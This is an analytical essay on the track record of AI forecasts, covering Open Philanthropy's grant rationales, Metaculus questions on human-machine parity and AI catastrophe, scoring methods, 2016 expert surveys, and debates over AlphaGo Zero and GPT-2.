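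That judgment looks very good. In December 2026 OpenAI and Google were still two of the three companies with the strongest models. The third, Anthropic, did not exist in 2017, but its chief executive, Amodei, was then an OpenAI researcher and an adviser to Open Philanthropy. The forecast strictly applies only if transformative AI arrives early, and nobody can yet say whether it will, but OpenAI has already become important.

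The forecast covered OpenAI's influence but not whether that influence would be good. The funder planned to ask later whether OpenAI had become a "significant positive force" for reducing risk and whether the funder's own involvement was helping, and people still disagree about both.

Critics questioned the stated reasons straight away. In April 2017, the comments on *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), a post by the former GiveWell analyst Ben Hoffman, discussed other possible motives. One was that OpenAI would have given the seat away for free, but wanted to appear to charge for it so that it could refuse other organisations. Hoffman thought most of this was probably true. Another was that Open Philanthropy just wanted to spend $30 million on AI and no other group could absorb that much. Hoffman replied that believing this would mean disbelieving part of the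 write-up.

In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a commenter who had gone back to messages from the time said that OpenAI's Sam Altman had been relaxed about the offer and would have been content with a refusal. The commenter thought people were wrong to believe that OpenAI might never have existed without the grant, and warned that the effect of any one board member is hard to establish.

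In a 2023 interview, Karnofsky said that part of the grant's purpose was to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time, which matches the 2017 explanation. He accepted that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare, but he thought that OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents. The 2017 write-up does not discuss the danger of speeding up AI. Karnofsky also thought the grant was from 2016, but the write-up is dated 2017.

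### Paying for both sides

In June 2016 Open Philanthropy also funded Hanson, Yudkowsky's old opponent. Two months earlier its staff interviewed him about why he doubted a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in AI's abilities. Open Philanthropy's *Professor Robin Hanson, Associate Professor of Economics, George Mason University* (2016) lists the topics, including how complex the brain is and how much advantage a new invention usually gives its owner.

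Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* describes a three-year grant of $277,435 for work by Robin Hanson. In his May 2015 proposal, attached to the university's *Proposal Budget Summary*, Hanson said he would assume that human-level AI came from people steadily accumulating software tools, with no single group in control, and work out the consequences for society.

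Neither Hanson nor Open Philanthropy was forecasting this scenario. Hanson had bet Fox in 2013 that ems would beat other kinds of AI, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it didn't necessarily consider the scenario the most likely one. Its main worry was that advanced AI might turn out "very different from other kinds of software".

The worry was justified. A language model gets most of its abilities from training, and its developers can't program them in one tool at a time. Hanson's other assumption has proved more accurate, since several companies compete at the frontier and none controls it.

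Within about a year and a half, Open Philanthropy funded Hanson to study a world without a dominant AI and gave MIRI two grants despite doubting MIRI's main research. A funder that wants to prepare for several futures has good reason to do this, so a grant alone doesn't show that the funder shared the recipient's expectations.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave small grants from donors' money on the advice of a few members, wrote more personally. Whoever was keenest on a grant usually explained it. Long Term Future Fund (2019) describes a round of $923,150 that April. One member admitted that some of the grants had easier public defences, but tried to give the reasons that had actually driven the decisions. Write-ups that make no such promise may give the easier defences instead.

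One rationale concerns Anand Srinivasan, who wanted to prove what particular AI systems can and cannot think about. His former business partner recommended him, and wrote that "under fast takeoff assumptions" a single rogue AI could cause human extinction. The partner did not say how likely a fast takeoff was, so quoting this as a forecast would be a mistake.

The fund gave a grant to Alex Turner, a doctoral student who was trying to define mathematically what it means for an AI to have a large impact on its surroundings, so that such impact could be limited. The member who recommended the grant thought this kind of work "very unlikely" to solve much of the central problem, but admired how Turner worked and trusted other researchers who were excited by it.

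The same member expected Metaculus to struggle without someone working on it full time, and recommended less than the $150,000 it requested. Metaculus was still running prominent forecasting contests in 2026, but that doesn't refute the prediction, because the grant was meant to help it hire someone full time.

### Forecasts about AI, organisations and grants

The table sorts the main statements by subject and gives the position in December 2026.

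| Statement | Subject | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a 10% chance of transformative AI (Karnofsky, 2016) | AI | May 2036 | Open |
| No machine able to do 95% of occupations within 10 years (Muehlhauser, 2016) | AI | By July 2026 | Correct |
| 50% chance that the Berkeley centre meets a spending and reputation test (2016) | Organisation | 2018 | Apparently unpublished |
| OpenAI "fairly likely" to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI comes early (2017) | Organisation | None | OpenAI is important; condition undecided |
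| Metaculus will struggle without a full-time champion (2019) | Organisation | None | Hard to judge |
| "Strong chance" of renewing MIRI's funding (2016) | Grant | 2017 | Correct |

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser put their AI forecasts in general background documents. The forecasts in individual grant write-ups were mostly about organisations. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's future importance as "fairly likely" and gave a precise probability only for the Berkeley centre.

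The funder's internal predictions followed the same pattern. Prieto (2022) reported in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that Open Philanthropy's staff had recorded 2,850 predictions by March 2022, across all the causes it supported. Of the seven examples he gave, six were about a grantee's work or the grant itself, such as whether a charity would hire new staff or whether the funder would want to renew the grant. The seventh was about a COVID-19 vaccine trial, and none was about progress in AI.

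Staff had marked 743 of the predictions true or false, and the average Brier score was 0.217. This is a little better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%, and close to the 0.21 of untrained forecasters in the first year of Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. The probabilities were mostly reasonable, but staff were not very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Events they had called more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight such predictions.

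Prieto acknowledged weaknesses in the data. The people who made the predictions usually scored them too, and had spent only seconds or minutes on most of them. Hundreds of overdue predictions had not yet been scored, and may have differed from the scored ones. About half of the predictions were about events no more than two years away. A respectable record on such predictions is therefore weak evidence about a 20-year forecast of transformative AI.

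In 2019, the funder commissioned a set of forecasts about AI itself from Metaculus (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Naik, a donor who tracks charitable giving, paid to have the funder's own predictions copied to PredictionBook, a public forecasting site. This independent copy is useful now that the funder has changed its name and web address.

### What the public reasons leave out

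Open Philanthropy's write-ups are more candid than most funders' announcements, but they are still public statements about partners. Recipients reviewed the pages on MIRI, OpenAI, Berkeley and Hanson before publication. The funder stated on the MIRI and OpenAI pages that the grant's investigator had reviewed the text but not written it.

Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in their explanation of the OpenAI grant that fully conveying their thinking about the grant's size would be "prohibitively difficult". They also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised the funder, shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. This doesn't show that the stated reasons were false, but they were the reasons the funder was willing to defend in public, and its private reasons may have been more complicated.

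The gap matters because of an accusation Yudkowsky made in late 2025. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he argued that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Open Philanthropy's money had followed bad estimates that human-level AI was most likely 30 years or more away and that the chance of utter ruin was 10% or less. He invited people to prove him wrong with evidence that people with shorter timelines and worse expectations had controlled substantial funding, and said that tolerating dissent would not count.

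A former researcher at the Berkeley centre, who had some inside knowledge, agreed that in about 2020 Open Philanthropy had a median estimate of roughly 30 years until advanced AI and put the chance of ruin at roughly 10%. But the researcher thought it deserved praise because, when most people assumed that advanced AI was far off, it had seen a real chance of it within two decades and put a lot of effort into preparing for that possibility.

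The older documents partly support both of them. In 2017 the funder described transformative AI within 20 years as "sooner than expected", which fits Yudkowsky's account of its timelines. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast doesn't contradict that account, because a 10% chance by 2036 is compatible with a median of 2050. Yudkowsky had anticipated the forecast being used as a defence, and compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that the ship would take on enough water to sink within the week.

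Yet Open Philanthropy gave the possibility of early transformative AI as a reason for the size of its OpenAI grant, so short timelines influenced a large amount of money even though the funder thought longer ones more likely. This answers part of Yudkowsky's charge, but not his question about who made the decisions. His claim about ruin is harder to check because these grant write-ups give no probability of catastrophe. In the OpenAI write-up, Open Philanthropy wrote only that it expected AI progress to be good for society overall and saw "some risks".

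Another commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by roughly two people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory after seven years, and people who weren't at the talk can't check it. Someone replied that people should more often publish hashes of beliefs they have to keep private. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which doesn't reveal the text but can be used later to prove that it hasn't changed.

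## 2016 to 2019: long-range questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, whose users gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of beating Lee, keeps a dated history of its forecasts, so users don't need a hash to prove what they believed. Between 2016 and 2019, they began forecasting on questions about AI decades ahead. Most of those questions are still open, and the figures people quote from them are often much newer than they look.

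### How a question works

A user writes a question, adds resolution criteria, and sets the dates when forecasting closes and when the answer is due. Anyone with an account can then make a forecast and revise it later. Forecasters give a probability for a yes-or-no question, or draw a curve that spreads their probability over the possible answers if the question asks for a date or a quantity.

Metaculus combines forecasts in two ways, according to a 2023 post by its staff. The community prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The "Metaculus Prediction" gives more weight to people with good records, then moves the result away from 50% to correct for common biases. Visitors to an open question normally see only the community prediction.

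Like Good Judgment Open, Metaculus averages scores over the time a question is open. It also scores the forecast at one fixed moment, the "spot scoring time", which for the older questions discussed here falls a day or two after they opened. Early forecasts therefore affect the scores, even though the site shows the latest one in large type.

### Parity before 2040

The best example is *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), a question about whether a machine would match educated people in a long interview. It opened on 1 December 2016. The page gives only the author's first name, but he is very probably Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor and a founder of both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (Future of Life Institute podcast, *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch*, 2017).

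Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a market on the same test with an earlier deadline, quotes the rules. Three expert interviewers question a machine and three graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science at leading universities. All four get the same questions over two hours. The interviewers choose questions that favour the humans, and a third party marks the answers without knowing whose they are. Everyone may use the internet but may not consult another person.

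This exam is demanding, but "parity" is a misleading name for it, because a machine could pass without being able to cook a meal, run a company or do a graduate student's job for a month. A forecaster could therefore give this question a high probability and still think that machines able to do all human work are far away.

In November 2025 the community prediction for parity was 96%, from about 2,800 forecasters. That figure doesn't show what forecasters believed when the question opened in December 2016, although the page displays it together with the opening date. About half of the 2,800 joined after October 2024, when Anthony's page listed 1,386 forecasters and a median of 97.5%.

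*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a long report on the danger from AI, records an older median of 54%, from mid-April 2021. If a machine passes the test in time, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.21, and the later forecast of 97.5% will score 0.0006. How accurate "the Metaculus forecast" looks will therefore depend on which one is used.

Even the 54% dates from more than four years after the December 2016 question, and after the release of GPT-3, so it doesn't show what people expected in 2016. The original forecast would have to come from the question's full history or a copy of the page from the time. Without it, the question is good evidence that people were already thinking about parity by 2040, but no evidence of how likely they thought it was.

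### When forecasts jump

In about 2018, Tamay tried to make part of the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky measurable with another question, *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?* Tamay wanted to know whether AI would advance in a few large lumps, which might let one team leap far ahead of the others. A direct test would need an agreed measure of AI progress, so Tamay used the forecasts on the parity question instead.

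Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* reproduces the definition. If $p$ is the probability of parity, the odds are $p/(1-p)$. Progress counts as surprising if the odds at least triple within two months, in both the community prediction and the Metaculus Prediction:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} \ge 3 \times \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

A rise from 60% to 81.8% would be enough, as would one from 90% to 96.4%.

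Odds are a sensible choice, because a move from 90% to 96% reflects much stronger evidence than a move from 50% to 56%. But a two-month window can miss a large change that happens gradually. Between April 2021 and October 2024 the community's odds on parity rose from about 1.2 to 1 to 39 to 1, a factor of 33. If they had risen steadily, they would have grown by only 18% every two months, too little to count as a surprise. Tamay's question was still open in October 2024, with a community prediction of 80%, so apparently no single jump had been large enough to count.

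The definition also measures opinion, which can jump without any sudden change in AI. The Go forecast jumped when DeepMind announced that it had beaten Fan Hui months earlier. If forecasters already expect a sudden leap, their forecast won't move much when it happens. A community forecast of 97.5% would have to reach 99.2% for the odds to triple.

Forecasts can follow events only loosely, as later questions show. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander traced the Metaculus community's predicted arrival date for a fairly modest kind of general AI. The date began at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, rose again for no obvious reason, and dropped sharply in April 2022, around the time Google published a paper on its language model PaLM. It hardly changed after ChatGPT and GPT-4, even though they astonished the public.

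Some forecasters thought the PaLM paper had confirmed that larger models would keep improving. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that a striking event often just prompts people to reconsider a question they have neglected. He had not updated his own forecast for about two years. Some of the movement in a community prediction is therefore a delayed response to older evidence.

### A catastrophe by 2100

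In October 2018 Metaculus users began to forecast global catastrophes, defined in the rules as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. One question in the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) was whether such a catastrophe, if it happened, would be due to a failure of AI. In September 2025 the community prediction was 27%, from 410 forecasters.

The 27% is the chance that AI would be the cause if a catastrophe happened, though it is easy to misquote as the chance of an AI catastrophe. If the chance of any global catastrophe by 2100 is 20%, for example, the chance of one caused by AI is about 5%. The community also gave a 20% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, which makes the chance of near-extinction from AI about 1% in this example.

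The definition also leaves out some outcomes that pessimists fear. If AI systems took control of the world but kept nearly everyone alive, the question would not count it because the population would not fall. Very few of the forecasters will be alive to receive their points when the question is due to resolve in January 2100, so the site's scoring gives them little reason to think hard.

A month later Metaculus (2018) opened a question on whether its own users would still regard AI as a global catastrophic risk in 2040. The community put the probability at 85% in February 2025. The question has the advantage that it can resolve without a catastrophe, but the forecast is only about what Metaculus users will think.

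### The questions Open Philanthropy paid for

People can learn more about the crowd's skill from questions that resolve within a few years. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years and prize money for good forecasts. Prieto scored the 69 that had resolved clearly by June 2023.

These questions were about quantities, so the Brier score does not apply directly. Prieto used a logarithmic score, which compares the crowd's curve with a flat one that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. In essence,

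$$\text{log score} = \log\frac{f(x)}{u},$$

where $f(x)$ is the density the crowd gave to the value that actually occurred and $u$ is the density of the flat curve. Zero means no better than the flat curve, and higher is better.

The average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this kind on the site. A score of 0.701 means that forecasters typically gave the true value 1.6 to 2 times the density of a flat curve, and 2.17 means about 4.5 to 9 times, depending on the base of the logarithm. About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat curve. Prieto concluded that the crowd had narrowly beaten chance.

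The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI forecasters. The person who writes a question also sets its range, and a very wide range makes the flat curve easy to beat. Some of the gap between 0.701 and 2.17 could come from the AI questions having narrower ranges or being harder. Still, the prizes evidently didn't produce unusually good forecasts.

Across all 69 questions, Prieto found no general tendency for the crowd to expect too much or too little progress, but the results differed by category. AI did better than expected on benchmarks (standard tests of ability). Computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than expected, and economic measures such as technology companies' share prices were slightly lower than expected.

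Prieto considered whether forecasters had underrated AI and overrated its effect on the world, but had doubts. One measure of computing power covered the world's largest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations rather than AI, and a count of papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts also came due before ChatGPT's release or very soon after it. The benchmark result is the most relevant to the dispute over speed, and it favours people who expected fast progress.

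When the crowd expected too much, it tended to be badly wrong. The true value was more likely to fall in the bottom tenth of the crowd's forecast distribution than between the 10th and 50th percentiles, though well-calibrated forecasts would put four times as many results in that higher range. Questions with a horizon of about two years did no worse than those with a horizon of less than a year. This is reassuring about two-year forecasts, but 2040 was more than twenty years away when people first forecast parity.

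### Why resolved dates mislead

A 2021 study of Metaculus's AI questions, which Prieto cites, had already considered whether forecasters expected progress too soon or too late. It found weak evidence that they expected too much. For 41 questions about whether a development would happen by a given date, the crowd's forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, there was only about a 2.5% chance of a count that low. But progress in one part of AI often helps another, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if they were independent. Most of these questions also ran for only a few months.

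Questions about when something would happen seemed to show the opposite, that the crowd expected events much too late. Of the seven that had resolved, six did so before the crowd's median date, five of them in the earliest quarter of its forecast.

Questions that resolved early prove very little about whether forecasters expected progress to be too slow. Imagine 100 questions that open in 2018, each about a different invention, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each invention a 10% chance of arriving by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2040. By 2021 about ten have arrived, all of them about two decades before the forecaster's median date. An analyst who looks only at resolved questions would conclude that the forecaster's dates were too late every time. That analysis leaves out the other ninety or so inventions, some of which will arrive after 2040.

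The remedy is to include the open questions and ask how many should have resolved by now. The 2021 study had 41 questions about dates. The crowd had given eleven of them at least a 25% chance of resolving by the time of the study. Even on the lowest reading of those forecasts, nearly six should have resolved, but only four had. This small sample suggests that, if anything, forecasters expected events slightly too early.

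The same mistake is easy to make in the wider argument about AI. Someone who lists milestones machines have reached, and finds that most old forecasts put them later, has left out everything that hasn't happened yet. The list can be good evidence that forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, but only if it also includes events that people expected by now but that haven't happened.

### Is 0.207 "near chance"?

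In 2023 a critic argued that Metaculus's yes-or-no forecasts on AI were near chance, citing a Brier score of 0.237. Metaculus staff answered that that score came from a small subset of the questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the community prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182. Always predicting 50% would have scored 0.25, and picking probabilities at random would have scored about 0.33.

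Their main argument was about what a good score looks like. If an event has a probability $p$ and a forecaster says exactly $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

For an event with a 30% chance, this comes to 0.21. So a forecaster can be right about every probability and still score worse than 0.207 if the questions are uncertain enough. One simulation assumed that the community's forecasts were perfectly calibrated, meaning that events it called 30% likely happened 30% of the time. The community still scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs.

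This shows that a score of 0.207 can come from good forecasting, but also from knowing very little. In the 2021 study, 11 of the 41 developments happened. A person who gave each a 27% chance would have scored 0.196, about the same as the crowd's 0.20. Nobody knew the 27% rate in advance, but a forecaster who assumed only that most breakthroughs don't arrive on schedule would have come close to that rate without knowing anything about AI.

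Accuracy also depends on when the forecast was made and which aggregate is used. A comment under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* gives scores for AI questions at several points before they resolved. Six months ahead, the community prediction scored 0.240, which is near chance, and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.119, which is very good. Both scores come from only 21 questions. People who quote Metaculus on AI nearly always quote the community prediction, because it is the one they can see.

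"Near chance" understates the site's overall record, particularly on questions about quantities and dates. On those, the community scored 0.096, better than the 0.172 for a flat curve, on a Metaculus measure that works like a Brier score averaged over every possible threshold. But the critic had a fair point about the public forecast on yes-or-no questions some months ahead. Metaculus staff also acknowledged that the questions covered everything from export bans to company strategy, and that doing well on them doesn't guarantee a good forecast of when general AI will arrive.

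In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) reported a Brier score of 0.22 on a year of AI forecasts and called it slightly better than chance. His best forecasts extended measured trends or were in fields he knew well, while the worse ones relied on the enthusiasm of a few experts or a vague sense that a topic was hot.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from the same year as the parity question. It is a useful comparison because the original answers are still available in print. The survey was sent to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied between May and June 2016.

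Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10% chance of this within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* noted that earlier surveys had median dates between 2035 and 2050. The stricter definition probably explains some of the difference, since an earlier survey had asked only about machines that could carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

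The researchers' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Some were asked instead when every occupation could be automated, which ought to have much the same answer. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 122 years. Forecasts were also later when researchers were asked how likely something was by a given year than when they were asked for the year it would become 50% likely. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those from North America in 74.

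The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, and a 20% chance that it would be extremely good. The median chance of machines becoming vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching human level was 10%. These answers date from 2016, unlike the large percentages on Metaculus's pages.

Later surveys show that experts' dates for human-level AI moved little before ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that some of the 2016 respondents answered again in 2019. Their combined date for a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076, even though AlphaGo had beaten the world's best Go players in those three years. Different researchers surveyed in 2019 gave 2060. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the date was still 2060 in 2022 and then fell to 2047 in 2023.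 People who remember experts steadily bringing their dates forward from 2016 are probably remembering the change after 2022.

The survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a school essay and winning at poker. In early 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, judged that AI had reached ten of them, compared with about nine implied by the experts' forecasts. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been 0.26 if the experts had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it 1.5 times sooner.

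Alexander reached a similar conclusion. He counted six milestones on which the experts had been too early and six on which they had been too late. Their median date for a high school history essay that would earn high marks was 2023, which he thought was exactly right. Rethink Priorities, however, marked that milestone as not yet reached, partly because a teacher had judged two of ChatGPT's history essays below average. The survey had asked when a well-funded laboratory *could* achieve each task within a year if it tried, so graders also had to guess about tasks nobody had attempted.

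The table compares the Brier scores.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 0.25 |
| Metaculus community, 64 AI questions | 0.207 |
| Metaculus Prediction, the same questions | 0.182 |
| Metaculus community, 21 AI questions, six months ahead | 0.240 |
| Metaculus Prediction, the same 21 | 0.119 |
| Brundage's forecasts for 2017 | 0.22 |
| AI researchers' 32 milestones from 2016, graded in 2023 | 0.21 |

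The forecasters answered different questions, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show that most of them did only a little better than someone who treated every outcome as equally likely.

### Predicting what had already happened

The researchers' good result looked worse after Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. The team kept the same wording, so the survey included several milestones that machines had already reached. For example, the poker program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019, and Alexander's judges accepted this as meeting the poker milestone. The median date given for that milestone was 2019 in the 2016 survey and 2027 in the 2022 survey.

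The researchers also expected AI to first write simple sorting programs in 2025, though it had already done so in 2021. Perhaps some respondents assumed they had misunderstood the question, since it is odd to be asked to predict something that has already happened. But ChatGPT appeared a few months after the survey, and the judges credited it with five new milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

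Alexander's explanation is that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, so they say a task that seems hard but possible is five or ten years away, whenever they are asked. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the median milestone date moved three years later. That is halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. If the researchers in 2016 picked numbers that sounded reasonable, some of their accuracy was luck, because several tasks that sounded moderately hard happened to take about as long as people usually guess for such tasks.

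Early grading also made the 2016 group's forecasts look more accurate than they were. The group thought AI would be able to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and in 2023 nobody could yet call that wrong. By December 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the forecast was about forty years too late. Even the 2022 group's date of 2037 was more than ten years too late. On Metaculus's questions about dates, early grading made forecasters' dates seem too late, but here it hid one of the group's largest errors in that direction.

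### Forecasters without camps

These records don't separate optimists from pessimists, which is their main limit for the dispute about the two groups. Metaculus accepts forecasts from anybody, as one commenter pointed out in *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions*. A person who gives parity by 2040 a 99% chance might look forward to it, as Kurzweil would, or expect it to kill everyone. The 85% that the community gave Kurzweil's side on Barnett's question about the bet with Kapor is ambiguous in the same way.

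A median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagreed. The 54% for parity in April 2021 could have come from a crowd that was mostly unsure, or from one group near 10%, another near 95% and a few people in between. In October 2024, the median was 97.5% but the mean was 83.2%, so the lower half of the forecasts must have averaged about two-thirds. On the catastrophe question, the range around the 27% was 13% to 54%.

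Metaculus scores its users individually, so someone with access to the data could in principle take the users who forecast both the danger of AI and the speed of its progress, group them by their answers on danger, and compare the groups' accuracy on questions about progress that have since resolved. The groups might be small, because far fewer people answered the catastrophe question than the parity question. The 2016 survey has a similar difficulty, since each researcher received a random selection of the questions.

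The closest thing to such a comparison is a small set of AI questions that Metaculus ran separately in late 2019 and early 2020 for a mix of its best forecasters and AI safety experts. Prieto reports an average log score of 1.766 on the eleven resolved questions about quantities, far above the 0.701 for the commissioned set. But Prieto gives only one average for the whole group, so the safety experts may have done better or worse than the other forecasters, and working on AI safety doesn't make someone a pessimist.

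## 2017 to 2019: reactions to AlphaGo Zero and GPT-2

Metaculus has plenty of numerical forecasts but doesn't sort its forecasters into camps. In arguments on blogs and Facebook, it is usually clear which side a person was on, but hardly anyone gave a probability. Between October 2017 and October 2019, people who followed AI argued about AlphaGo Zero, GPT-2 and a hypothetical robot that fetches coffee. These were some of the last big arguments before the release of GPT-3 in 2020 shifted the debate to other topics.

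### Go without human teachers

In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a stronger program than the one that had beaten Lee Sedol. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and within three days it was better than any person. Earlier versions had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, but AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero in favour of his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. Hanson had stressed accumulated knowledge, but the program ignored centuries of human Go theory and played better as a result. Hanson had also expected AI projects to depend on components from many other firms, and DeepMind seemed to have used very few. In two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to playing far better than all of them. Yudkowsky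 thought this meant that something like FOOM could happen even without self-improvement. The MIRI text is a lightly edited copy of his post from 20 October, so the date and argument are reliable.

Hanson replied on LessWrong the day after Yudkowsky posted there. He wrote that computer scientists already had many simple, general tools, such as methods for sorting lists, that beat people at narrow tasks. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and that AlphaGo Zero was just one more tool. He thought progress had been slow when averaged over everything people do, and he had estimated that at past rates human-level AI "might take centuries".

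Several readers thought the news had to count as some evidence. The reply, evidently from Hanson, compared the news to a big terrorist attack. An attack is weak evidence that attacks are becoming more common, but each day without one is weak evidence that they aren't, and all this evidence together may cancel out.

Hanson's estimate of centuries looks poor now. He extrapolated it from past rates of progress, so he could say that the rate changed. But he had bet on ems in 2013 for much the same reason, so the estimate seems to have been close to his real view.

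The most useful comment under Hanson's reply came from someone who leaned towards his side. When asked what would change their mind, they named a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable while staying just as simple. The commenter wrote that AlphaGo Zero might be part of such a trend, but that a single example was very little evidence. The other person in the exchange counted it as a third or fourth example, but conceded that there had been no comparable success in unsupervised learning, in which a program learns from data that nobody has labelled.

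Sixteen months later OpenAI announced GPT-2, which learned from unlabelled text, and GPT-3 had nearly the same design but was about a hundred times larger. These models provided much of the evidence that someone on Hanson's side had said in advance would count against that side. The evidence counts against Hanson's belief that AI needs many specialised parts, but much less against his belief that no single project would leave the rest behind. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo returned to Yudkowsky's post after GPT-3 and wrote that much of it applied to the new models too. A year later he judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of its rivals, who had by then caught up.

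Another commenter, who had discussed the matter with people at MIRI, made a bolder claim for Yudkowsky's side. The commenter thought that with general reasoning "you just get all the capabilities at once", probably, and perhaps few useful products before then. The commenter was confident that machines would not master chemistry long before mechanical engineering. That prediction has held up fairly well, since language models improved at many subjects together. The suggestion about products was wrong, since by 2026 more than a billion people used AI that nobody considered finished.

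### A forecast about chess

Only one disagreement under Yudkowsky's post had a quick and clear result. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that AlphaGo Zero's method should work for chess with almost no changes, and wouldn't have been shocked if it easily beat the best programs. The commenter gjm expected the leading conventional program, Stockfish, to win on equal hardware because it would search more positions, and suspected that a chess program might play best with no neural network at all.

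In December DeepMind reported that a version of the program had beaten Stockfish after a day's training. gjm was impressed but estimated how much Stockfish would gain from the same hardware. DeepMind's chips had perhaps 5,000 times the processing power of Stockfish's, or about twelve doublings. At 20 rating points per doubling, Stockfish would gain about 240 points, enough to score roughly 80% against its old self. That was slightly better than DeepMind's program had done, so gjm's theory narrowly held. It failed in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network and the program became much stronger on ordinary processors.

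Fourteen of the comments under Yudkowsky's post date from 2017, and none of them mentions language models. "entirelyuseless2", probably the person who claimed to have paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, came close. This commenter pointed out that most of what people know comes from other people, and argued that, unlike in Go, where everything a player needs is on the board, most of any general AI's knowledge would "have to come from the testimony of human beings." The comment describes well how language models learn, but it went almost unnoticed.

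### GPT-2 and the people who expected more

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in text from the internet, but the model could continue a prompt for several paragraphs in a suitable style. OpenAI admitted that the model's scores on many tests were far below the best, but thought such tasks could still benefit from the method, "given sufficient (unlabeled) data and compute". It held back the full model for fear of misuse.

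Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academic language researchers had mostly reacted badly, calling the model "nothing special" and OpenAI's secrecy a bid for publicity. GPT-2 was indeed mainly a larger version of an existing design, but a researcher could believe that and still expect a much larger version to do far more.

Scott Alexander came closer than most to expecting this. A machine learning researcher had told him that GPT-2 was a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended up the internet. Alexander answered that people blend their experience too, only more finely. He thought GPT-2 was worse than a brain because it was less powerful, not because it was doing "a different thing". If he was right, a more powerful version should close some of the gap, though one can't tell from his argument how long that would take.

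Commenters on another of his posts, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (Alexander, 2019), made firmer predictions. AISec, who worked with such models, expected GPT-2's design to gain a component to track people and events in a story, such as who was dead, in a "couple of years". AISec thought that, combined with an outline-writing program, it could bring machine storytelling to a grade-school level "in the next year or so".

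AISec was roughly right about the pace of progress but wrong about the method. GPT-3 appeared sixteen months later, and its stories were more consistent mainly because the model was bigger. It is arguable whether GPT-3 wrote as well as a schoolchild, but ChatGPT clearly did by the end of 2022.

In the same thread, Michael Watts went through GPT-2's story about a battle in Middle-earth line by line. In the story, the dwarf Gimli kills an orc without taking part in the fighting, and two orcs lie defeated "for miles and miles". Watts compared GPT-2 to a patient with Wernicke's aphasia, a brain disorder that leaves people speaking fluently without making sense, and concluded that GPT-2 had no model of the world.

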